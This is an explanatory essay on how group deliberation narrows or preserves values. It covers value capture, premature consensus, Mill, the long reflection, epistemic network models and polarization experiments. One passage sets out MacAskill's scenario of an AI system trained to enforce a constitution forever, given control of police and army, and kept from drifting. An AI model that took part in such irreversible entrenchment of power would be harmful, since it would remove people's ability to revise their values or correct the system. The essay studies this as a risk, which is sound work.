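# Group deliberation and the narrowing of values

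## What does it mean for a group's values to narrow, and how is it measured?

A group's values narrow when the number or range of values it holds, considers or can return to falls. Discussion can cause this, since people may wear down one another's doubts, but it can also guard against it, since they may correct one another's mistakes. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have studied both possibilities. The question has more recently been asked about AI systems that moderate discussions, speak for people in them, or advise very many people separately.

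An experiment on moral dilemmas shows why the two possibilities are hard to tell apart. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* (Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025), 200 people in groups of four considered ten trolley-type dilemmas, in which someone can save several lives by sacrificing one. Each person first rated privately how moral the action was. The group then talked until it agreed on a joint rating, and afterwards each person rated the action privately again. Within the groups, the average variance of the private ratings fell from about 5.9 to about 3.4, and the distance between the private ratings and the joint one roughly halved.

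These people may have learned something or conformed. They gave the last rating in private, so they were not just saying things they disbelieved in front of the group. But a person may also conform by adopting a verdict because it is the group's. In an experiment by Kundu and Cummins, reviewed in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, people judged moral dilemmas among confederates of the researchers, and their judgments shifted towards those of the confederates. In the groups of four, by contrast, everyone was a real participant and could offer real arguments. A researcher might separate the two explanations by giving some people the arguments without revealing how many others accepted them, or by returning weeks later with a new dilemma that involves the same principle. Brain recordings do not show which explanation is right, because people may follow an argument just as closely when they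 give way to it as when it persuades them. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory did find slightly more alignment in groups whose members' activity rose and fell together in a left frontal region involved in speech, but the model explained only about 5% of the variation, and the link appeared in only one of the two blood signals they recorded.

### Deliberation, values and opinions

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before they judge or decide. *Deliberation and Development* (2015) defines it minimally, as communication about common concerns that involves "weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests". This distinguishes deliberation from voting and bargaining, the other two ways a democratic society makes decisions. People who deliberate may still be swayed by something other than the reasons given.

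People can change their opinions without changing their values. A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as equality or free speech. A factual belief is about how things are. A policy opinion is about what a government or an organisation should do, and it usually depends on both values and factual beliefs. Someone who stops supporting a wealth tax after learning how little it would raise may care about equality as much as before. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh makes a similar distinction: free speech and freedom of religion can conflict over a display of the Ten Commandments outside a courthouse, while debates about legislation also involve questions of fact. Most experiments on group discussion measure factual beliefs or policy opinions, so their results are only indirect evidence about values.

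A few studies come closer to measuring values. McKie, Shrimpton and colleagues (2009), in *Treatment costs and priority setting in health care*, brought 41 people together in six groups and asked which of three general principles for setting health priorities came nearest to their own view. After discussion, 30 of them rejected the most cost-effective principle. Their choice was a judgment about values, or nearly so, but offering only three principles limited how much diversity the study could find.

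### Value capture and value collapse

A group can also keep its name for a value while losing most of what it once meant by it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this can happen. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and enters a setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit and typically simplified version of one of them. Value capture occurs when that version, unaltered, comes to dominate the person's or group's reasoning in that part of life.

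His first example is a couple on holiday who would not go to the opera because it gave them too few steps on their fitness trackers. Wearing a tracker does not by itself count as capture. A walker who asks after a few months whether counting steps has made her feel better, and stops counting if it has not, is still using the number to pursue a fuller idea of health.

This can happen to groups too. In Nguyen's experience, a group may agree that it cares most about fostering curiosity, yet make its day-to-day decisions by whatever clear metric is at hand. He calls this application capture, in which people keep the stated value but apply it according to the metric. A survey of what members say they value would therefore find no change.

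A group can also produce the simplified version of its values itself. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. After long discussion, the faculty settled on two targets, 5% more teaching posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but nobody could track those over the years as representatives changed. He calls such cases value swamping. Although the members took part and approved of the result, the process filtered out whatever they could not state in terms that everyone could check. Nguyen thinks shared targets may still be worth the loss of nuance in some cases, such as cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates.

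Value collapse is the process by which a simplified statement of a value crowds out the richer value and weakens people's ability to notice what is missing. People pay more attention to what they value, so a very explicit measure also sharply limits what they attend to. For example, an applicant who chooses law schools by their ranking has little reason to visit a lower-ranked school that serves its local community, so she never discovers that she would have preferred it. Because she doesn't see her mistake, she has no reason to revise the measure, and it becomes fixed. A summary of Nguyen's lecture on the subject, the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Value Collapse*, describes the end state: "Hyper-clarity represents a value as finalised".

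How often the whole sequence occurs is an empirical question, and Nguyen's evidence is largely historical and sociological case studies. One of them suggests that a warning is not enough to stop the sequence. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report explaining how much the ranking left out. Governments largely ignored the report and tried to improve their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it.

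Nora Ammann (2023) extended the idea of value collapse beyond metrics. *Premise one* holds that human values are malleable. The argument then distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value changes by how they come about, above all by whether the person directs the change and could stop or reverse it. For example, the change is legitimate if someone grows to love jazz by going to concerts on a hunch that there is something in the music, but not if a cult drills that love into them. On this view, value collapse is harmful because it blocks legitimate change, and any other process that does so causes the same harm. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* applies this to AI systems, arguing that they should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that suggested new hobbies only from a user's existing tastes could prevent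 legitimate changes even if it never showed the user a score.

People are often unsure which of their values are ultimate, and while they are unsure they have reason to keep those values open to revision. The objection that nobody should want their ultimate values to change, and that people revise only their view of the means, may be right about an ideally consistent person.

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values has become dominant and very hard to revise. Premature consensus is agreement that a group reaches before it has examined the alternatives well enough to justify giving them up. Mellody (2025), in *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, studied a Reddit forum where people judge one another's conduct, and found that members favoured agreement while a consensus was weak, dissent once it was moderate, and neither when it was strong.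 A group that reaches consensus prematurely skips the phase in which its members favour dissent.

### Measuring the change

When people place themselves on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, the simplest measure is the change in the mean, which shows whether the group as a whole has moved and in which direction. Variance measures how far apart the members are. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of people.

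Neither of these registers who moved past whom. For that, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the answers before and after. Take every possible pair of people. If the one who gave the higher answer before still gives the higher answer afterwards, the pair has kept its order; otherwise it has swapped. Leaving ties aside,

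tau = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means that people's opinions are in the same order after discussion as before, and −1 means that the order has completely reversed. If everyone moves up two points, or every gap shrinks by half, tau stays at 1. A lower tau means more opinion mixing, Goyal and colleagues' term for how much discussion changes the order of people's opinions.

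Five people are enough to show the difference.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Variance | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 10 | |
| First outcome | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Second outcome | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Before the discussion, the squared distances from the mean are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16. They add up to 40, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 10. The variance falls to 2.5 in both outcomes because they contain the same five numbers. All ten pairs keep their order in the first outcome, but in the second four keep it and six swap, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

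The first outcome looks like conformity, since everyone has simply moved halfway to the middle. Regression to the mean would look the same, because a very high or very low first answer is often partly an accident that the person does not repeat. The second outcome looks more like reconsideration, since B has moved from 3 to 7, past the group's average, and drift towards the middle would not carry anyone that far.

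Neither pattern proves its explanation. Five people who all heard the same good argument, and gave it equal weight, could each move halfway to the middle and keep their order. B may have crossed over to please D. Chance alone can also produce a low tau in a group this small, since 49 of the 120 possible orders in which five people could finish give a tau of −0.2 or lower. Larger samples reduce that problem but don't remove it, because people answer the same question slightly differently each time. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared people who deliberated with a control group who only filled in the survey twice. The controls also drew closer together on nearly every question, and their typical tau was already below 0.4. Only the difference from a control group like that one counts as an effect of deliberation.

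Two more measures concern what a group loses. The range of options considered can be measured crudely as the part of the scale that members' positions span, which shrinks from 1–9 to 3–7 in both outcomes. A better measure counts the distinct options that members raised and discussed, which requires a transcript. The survival of minority positions is the share of the less popular views that at least one member still holds afterwards. It has to be measured separately because a lone dissenter has little effect on variance. In a group of 100 with 99 people at 6 and one at 0, the variance is only 0.36, so it would fall only slightly if the dissenter joined the majority. A position can also survive after nobody holds it if members can still state the case for it, but ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 can't show whether they can.

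### Diversity within a group and between groups

All these measures depend on where the researcher draws the boundary of the group. In one study, 63 citizens of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions with people from their own city. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* that diversity fell within the groups and the division between the two cities grew.

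Views can narrow within groups while the groups move further apart, as an invented example shows. Three people in one town start at 1, 3 and 5, and three in another start at 5, 7 and 9. After talking only among themselves, the first three all stand at 2 and the second three all stand at 8. Disagreement within each town has vanished, but the gap between the towns' averages has grown from 4 points to 6. Across all six people, diversity has risen if a researcher measures it by variance, which went from 8 to 10.8, but fallen if measured by the number of distinct positions, which went from five to two.

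Values can also narrow across groups, when the groups become more alike even though members within each still disagree. Nguyen, drawing on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, gives the example of American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* began to rank them, the schools pursued different missions. Some prepared students for corporate work, while others concentrated on legal research or on serving poorly represented communities. Most have since shifted their focus to the figures that determine their rank, chiefly the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. Staff at any one school may disagree about teaching as much as before, so a researcher would have to compare schools with one another to detect the narrowing.

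## When is agreement about values premature?

Narrowing the range of values in public life is not always a loss. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, for example, and few people regret that. But it is hard for a group to judge whether it has examined the alternatives well enough to give them up, because people who settle a question too early usually feel as sure as people who settle it at the right time.

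### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic treatment of this question, John Stuart Mill argues that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as if it were absolute certainty. Yet every age has held opinions that later ages found false or absurd. People admit this in general but forget it in particular cases, especially when everyone around them agrees. Someone who distrusts his own judgment relies on that of "the world", by which he means his party, sect, church or class. But the same causes that made him an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

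Mill accepted that people must act on opinions that may be wrong, as governments do when they raise taxes and fight wars without certainty. But he did not think this justified suppressing a doctrine that governments sincerely think dangerous. He saw a great difference between presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it and assuming it true in order to stop anyone from trying. He thought people may rely on their judgment only while the means of correcting it remain "constantly at hand". On this view, a group can settle a question enough to act on it, for instance by passing a law, and still leave it open to challenge.

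Mill had other reasons for wanting opposition. Rival doctrines are often each partly true, so the losing side may hold a truth that the winning side lacks. And when nobody contests a true belief, the people who hold it keep repeating the words but forget much of what they mean. This resembles Nguyen's value collapse, though a lack of opponents causes it rather than a metric.

Mill called the gradual narrowing of opinion "at once inevitable and indispensable", and thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and weight of uncontested truths. Where no real opponents remained, he wanted teachers to find another way to press the difficulties of a question on their pupils as forcefully as an opponent would.

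His argument is mainly about silencing by law or public feeling. It doesn't cover how long a group should keep looking when nobody is silencing anyone.

### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could let whoever holds power entrench their values for as long as civilisation lasts. He therefore thinks humanity should first aim for what he calls the long reflection, a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other star systems. Until then, he favours free speech, political experiment and more cultural diversity.

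MacAskill does not think leaving societies alone would be enough. Competition between cultures rewards fertility, economic growth and military power, and a culture can have all of these without being morally better. He considers international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. This leads to what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

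In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks the paradox is worse than MacAskill allows. A body strong enough to hold back change for centuries and limit competition between nations would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually, but central regulation to do so much faster. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. His first point seems hard to answer, but it counts much more against centrally managed reflection than against MacAskill's call for experiment, which Hanson shares.

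### How honest inquirers settle too early

A group can also drop the better option even when everyone in it is honest, open-minded and free to speak. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a computer model to show how this can happen, building on work by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

His introductory example has four medical researchers, A to D, who know how well an old treatment works and wonder whether a new one is better. Each uses the treatment she currently thinks is better. C and D think the new one is probably better, so they try it, while A and B stay with the old one and learn nothing about the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both have bad luck. Each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

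Each researcher updates her probability by Bayes' rule. She converts it to odds and multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, for each bad result she hears about. D starts at a probability of 0.66, or odds of 1.94. Her own result lowers the odds to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, so she would carry on with the new treatment. C's result lowers them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so she stops.

| Probability that the new treatment is better | A | B | C | D |
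|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiments | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| If each knows only her own result | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| If everyone shares results | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Once they share results, all four prefer the old treatment. Nobody tries the new one again, so they can't get the evidence that would correct their mistake. The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's experiment, she would have run another of her own.

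The full model repeats this over many rounds. Researchers start with random beliefs and see only the results of those they are connected to. Zollman compared fully connected groups, where everyone sees all the results, with rings, where each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed much sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse treatment. With ten researchers, and success rates of 50% for the old treatment and 50.1% for the new one, the fully connected group settled on the better treatment in about 89% of runs and the ring in about 97%. In a ring, unlucky results discourage only the researcher who gets them and the two neighbours who see them, so others keep testing.

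The history of peptic ulcers may be a real case of premature agreement. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer looked for bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found none, but he used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it took about thirty years to regain support. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it was right.

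In a 2010 extension of the model, Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Sparse communication can supply it, and so can stubbornness, since researchers with strong initial views don't give up after one bad result. Combining them does harm, because researchers who are both stubborn and poorly informed may never agree. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can delay agreement on a theory that works.

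Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions and found that less communication does not often help. With ten researchers who each treat 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from the ring. Among 100 researchers with the original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

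The effect therefore appears only when the problem is hard, because the options are nearly equal, the group is small or each round brings in little data. Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that withholding data is an odd remedy for having too little of it. They would prefer that researchers keep exploring the option that looks worse, or that everyone require stronger evidence before dropping it. In a related model, researchers who tried the apparently inferior option 35% of the time did better when they shared everything. But transient diversity was still needed in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. These models are highly simplified, and Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, concludes that whether more connections help depends on the kind of problem a community faces.

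### What could play the part of evidence?

The researchers in Zollman's model disagree about which treatment works, but they agree on what it means for a treatment to work. People who disagree about values often disagree about what would count as success. A community devoted to ambition and one devoted to contentment might each consider the other a failure.

Living by a value is the closest thing to a clinical trial of it. Mill thought that people gain more by letting one another live as each thinks best than by forcing everyone to live as the rest think best. He added that people need discussion to interpret experience. But living by a value can change the person judging it, so a convert's satisfaction may show that the new life is good, or only that conversion changed what the convert finds satisfying.

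Arguments can supply another kind of evidence by showing that two of a person's commitments conflict, or that one of them rests on a factual error. The missing evidence is often testimony from the people a practice harms. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill note that groups that suffered discrimination won much of their progress by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do any of this, though people slaughter roughly 200 million of them each day.

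In Zollman's model, information about an option comes only from those who pursue it. This applies to values even without an agreed measure of success, since if nobody lives by a value, nobody finds out what living by it is like. Questions of value also look hard by the standards of Rosenstock and colleagues, because there are few societies to compare, each tries few arrangements, and the results take generations to arrive and are hard to interpret. If there is something to find out about values, the case for transient diversity is probably stronger for them than for drugs.

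### Would reflection bring people to the same values?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

They regard present agreement as weak evidence. Almost everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for nearly any purpose, so people with very different ultimate values can all want them. The agreement may break down as technology lets people pursue their ultimate values more exactly. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure might design a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who cares about satisfying preferences would think that a poor life. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may diverge as they do more. Similarly, two people who start walking from the same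 spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever way each goes, but perhaps not after a hundred miles.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, good reasoning might lead people towards the same beliefs, but the truth could turn out to be strange and demanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two views of how moral belief relates to motivation. If believing a moral claim always gives a person some motive to act on it, people may prefer not to learn claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth but not act on it, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

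Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. On one version of anti-realism, the right values for a person are those she would hold after reflecting in the way she endorses. This brings morality closer to what she already cares about, but it removes most of the reason to expect different people to reach the same values. People start from different intuitions and differ over how to reflect, such as how much weight to give to simplicity and how far to let an argument move them from their initial views. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best. That difference might matter enormously in a future that people could design in detail.

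A long reflection could end in disagreement even if no one reflected badly. This is a serious difficulty for any version of the long reflection that counts on a single answer at the end, since such a version may underestimate how deep pluralism goes. It also affects what "premature" can mean. For a realist, an agreement is premature if the group stopped before it could have found its mistakes; for an anti-realist, it is premature if the members would have rejected it after the kind of reflection they endorse. In both cases, the practical question is whether the group stopped too soon.

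Compromise could sometimes let a group act together without any member giving up a value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a minority wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Or people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could build one society that has both.

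Bargaining works less well between people who want the same resources for incompatible ends, such as two faiths that would each devote everything to worshipping a different god. It also rewards threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless those who do care make concessions. Majority voting can also prevent compromise if the majority bans something that it values little but a minority values highly. And if only a few people hold power, many values will have nobody to bargain for them.

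### How early choices could last

Reflection and compromise can do little once values are locked in. No ruling outlook has lasted for ever, but MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this is weak evidence about the future. Past rulers died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths, but technology could remove all three limits.

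He describes how a dominant power might preserve a constitution. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that system control of the police and the army. It would also store copies of the system in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted, as if Americans could still ask Madison and Hamilton to interpret their constitution.

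Values could also last without such a regime. If parents and companies can choose the preferences of the children and digital minds they create, each generation may pass on its own moral views intact, and moral progress may need newcomers who do not share them. People might also alter their own minds to make their religious faith immune to evidence or their loyalty to a party permanent. MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, measured as variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

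Hanson doubts that long life brings stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, yet their values often change greatly, and software that nobody maintains stops working. A commenter on MacAskill's summary *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* suggested that self-modification and newly designed beings would make the world less stable. That may well be right where many parties compete, but it is less reassuring if a single power controls the technology and wants nothing to change.

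### Exploration and its traps

Exploring as many values as possible, which all this seems to favour, has a risk that Zollman's model leaves out. His researchers can try a treatment and go back, but some outlooks are easy to adopt and hard to give up. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention ideas, which they compare to black holes, that people are likely to adopt merely by considering them and that then make them less likely to change their minds again. If a group explores everything together, all its members could adopt one of these ideas and lose their other values.

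Letting small groups explore separately reduces the danger, just as a ring network limits how far a run of bad luck spreads. If one community falls into a trap, the others can see what happened. But separation also slows the spread of good ideas and leaves people in the trap with fewer outsiders to help them out.

Forbidding dangerous ideas would be a poor solution because it again raises Mill's question of who is entitled to decide which ideas are traps. It seems safer to judge a community by how it treats its members than by what it believes. A community that punishes people for leaving, or forbids them to read its critics, is a trap even if its doctrine is true.

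Some people will not want to explore their ultimate values, and this need not be a failing. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, a person might conclude that their partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go to something else. Few people today would act on that conclusion, and many would see the self who reached it as alien. A person can reasonably keep a commitment to their partner. Mill's objection applies only if they also try to stop others from questioning it.

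### A test of prematurity

A group's agreement about values is more likely to be premature the less its members examined those values, the less independently they judged them, and the harder the agreement is to reverse.

One can judge what a group examined by asking which alternatives it considered and who spoke for them. Mill thought people need to hear an opposing case from someone who believes it, in its most persuasive form, and not only from their own teachers. If the alternative is a way of life, the group should also have heard from people who have lived it and from people it affects.

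If we count how many people agree, we can easily overestimate how many reached their view independently. In Zollman's example, four researchers agree, but their agreement rests on only two experiments. The same can happen with whole societies. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere and correct, but it adds little independent support to the view the government already held.

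An agreement is reversible if members can reopen the question when they change their minds and someone still knows enough about the alternatives to return to them. An expiry date helps, and Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. The harder an agreement is to undo, the more examination and independence it needs beforehand. Four strangers who agree on a joint rating of a trolley problem have examined little, but this matters less because they can change their minds the same evening.

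The agreement against slavery does well on this test, though not perfectly. Slavery's defenders had centuries to make their case, and the people they enslaved supplied testimony that earlier generations had ignored. The number of countries that agree overstates how many judged independently, because many abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. A ban on slavery also leaves room for reversal, since a free society can still let people argue about the ban, whereas slavery deprives the enslaved of the means to object. A constitution that AI systems enforced for ever would leave no such room, so the people writing it would need to have examined the alternatives more thoroughly, and with more independent judgments, than any group has yet managed.

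## Why do like-minded groups become more extreme?

When people who share an outlook talk it over, they often come away with a stronger version of the view they started with. Psychologists call this group polarization. The term describes a change within a single group, which may have no opponents, whereas polarization in everyday politics means that two camps are moving apart.

### How psychologists found the effect

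In 1961, James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found evidence against most researchers' view that committees compromise and so avoid risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts the study in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Stoner gave groups of male management students twelve problems. In one, someone with a secure job for life is thinking of joining a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to name the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. The students answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again.

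In 12 of the 13 groups, the joint decisions were riskier than the members' typical first answers. Of the private answers, 39% also became riskier, 16% became more cautious and the rest stayed the same.

Psychologists used the term "risky shift" for groups' tendency to favor riskier choices after discussion, but some problems reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, and those that leaned strongly at the start moved the most.

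In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the same thing happens to attitudes. French students who discussed President de Gaulle came to like him more, and those who discussed Americans came to like them less. According to EBSCO's overview, the pair found polarization likely on any subject that people care about personally. Later experiments tested attitudes closer to values. After talking with like-minded people, white Americans inclined to racial prejudice became less willing to blame white racism for the conditions of African Americans in cities, while those not inclined to prejudice became more willing.

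Sunstein describes a statistical regularity with exceptions, despite using the word "law" in his title. Some groups don't become more extreme, and a persuasive minority can pull a group the other way.

### Arguments, comparison and identity

Ordinary conformity can't explain the effect. If people simply moved towards the average of their group, the average would stay where it was.

One explanation is that most of the arguments like-minded people can offer each other favour the same side. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a policy and one against it. The argument against is the same for all three, but the arguments for it are all different. After they talk, each knows six arguments for the policy and still only one against, so at least one of them will probably support it more strongly. This can happen even if everyone is sincere and nobody cares what the others think of them.

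Many people want to be a little bolder than those around them, or a little more committed to equality, and they assume that they are until they hear what the others think. In a group of people who all care about equality, some discover that they are only average and adopt a stronger position to get back above the average, which raises it. In one experiment, people who learned one another's positions without any discussion still shifted their views, about half as far as people who talked. Sunstein points out that this doesn't prove they were protecting their image, because other people's positions are also information about what is sensible.

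Group identity is a third explanation. The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues argued that people who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the position they consider typical of it. That position may be more extreme than the group's average, especially when members contrast themselves with a rival group. Russell Spears and his colleagues tested the role of identity with first-year psychology students who discussed issues such as nuclear power and theatre subsidies. Some students worked at computers in separate rooms, while others sat facing one another. The researchers told some students they were taking part as group members and encouraged others to think of themselves as individuals. Opinions polarized most among students in separate rooms who thought of themselves as group members, and least among those in separate rooms who thought of themselves as individuals. The anonymity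 of separate rooms seems to have strengthened whichever identity the researchers had encouraged.

Explanations based on arguments and on comparison lead to different predictions when a group contains two opposed camps. Discussion should drive the camps apart if people mainly want to outdo their own side, but bring them together if people mainly respond to arguments, because each camp hears arguments it had been missing. Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein tested this with 455 students in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978). The camps moved much closer together, though there was also some ordinary polarization. They converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies such as capital punishment, where most people had already heard the arguments.

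Burnstein and Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone could adequately explain why groups become more extreme. Their critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron thought that comparing themselves with others motivated people to shift their views, and that arguments mostly helped them do so. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis later found support for both mechanisms, with larger effects for arguments.

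People may also persuade themselves by repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others discuss it. Those who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments.

Groups sometimes become more extreme because one side is easier to argue for. Sunstein and his colleagues studied mock juries that set punitive damages against companies. When the typical juror favoured any award, the jury tended to choose a higher one, even if the jurors had started low. Most of the law students they later asked agreed that it was easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one, since a juror can always say that the company needs a strong signal. Values that are harder to state forcefully may lose influence in the same way.

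A person who changes her mind because of a new argument has learned something, even if she heard only one side. If she shifts to keep her standing in the group or to resemble a typical member, she is conforming to the group's ideal rather than its average view. Learning and conformity probably both occur in most discussions, and the size of the shift doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When is it rational to become more extreme?

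People can reasonably leave a discussion more certain than any of them was before it. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) discuss this possibility in *Extremism and Social Learning*. Suppose three people have no idea whether a new law will reduce crime, so each starts at odds of 1 to 1. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the law works as if it doesn't, which raises their odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. When they share what they found, each doubles the odds twice more and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%, so all three are justified in holding a more extreme view than before.

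Suppose instead that all three read the same newspaper article. They have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 67%. If two read the article and the third found independent evidence, they should reach odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. People who treat every opinion as independent will reach 89% in all three cases.

Glaeser and Sunstein think that most people are "credulous Bayesians", who update their beliefs on what others say but make too little allowance for where it came from. They say this leads people astray when speakers share common sources, when the group is highly unrepresentative, and when people speak to win approval or to manipulate.

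An unrepresentative group can mislead its members even if their evidence is independent. If an organiser invited the three people because their evidence favoured the law, each could have predicted what the other two would say. Hearing it should hardly change their views, because thirty other people may have found evidence against the law and not been invited.

When members of a group share a source for their values, it is often an upbringing, a church or a favourite author, and it may be so familiar that nobody mentions it.

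### The Colorado experiment

In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Boulder and Colorado Springs, as Sunstein (2009) recalls in *Going to Extremes*. They screened people so that each of the ten groups shared its city's political leaning. The groups considered whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action for disadvantaged groups, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions anonymously before and after their group discussed each question and tried to reach a joint decision.

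Sunstein and colleagues found that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the cities moved apart even as opinions within each group became more alike. Participants answered anonymously, which rules out the possibility that they were only pretending to agree with their group. Regression to the mean can't explain the shift either, because it would have made opinions more moderate. But the experiment had no mixed groups for comparison, so it can't show how much of the change was due to the groups being like-minded.

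Another invented example shows how much the outward movement matters for the whole population. The three members of one group start at 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the three members of another start at 2, 3 and 4. The table compares what happens if each group only converges on its own average with what happens if it polarizes.

| | First group | Second group | Variance within each group | Variance across all six people |
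|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Convergence only | 7, 7, 7 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Polarization | 8, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.3 | 13.6 |

Both kinds of discussion narrow the spread of views within each group, but only polarization widens it across the population. (Some researchers divide by six people instead of five when calculating the variance, which gives a rise from 4.7 to 11.3.) The variance comes almost entirely from the gap between the groups, whose averages were 4 points apart before discussion and 6.7 points apart after it. Four people were near the middle before the discussion, but afterwards nobody was between 2 and 8.

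### Like-minded groups that did not polarize

Several later experiments with enclaves, discussion groups of people who already lean the same way, found less polarization than the Colorado results would suggest.

In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) analysed a Finnish experiment in which 207 people with clear views on immigration spent a day discussing it, some in like-minded groups and some in mixed ones. Organisers gave everyone a factual briefing, and trained moderators ran the groups. On a scale from 0 to 14, where higher scores are more favourable to immigration, the scores of opponents in like-minded groups rose from 5.05 to about 5.7, and reached 6.15 three weeks later. Supporters in like-minded groups also became slightly more favourable.

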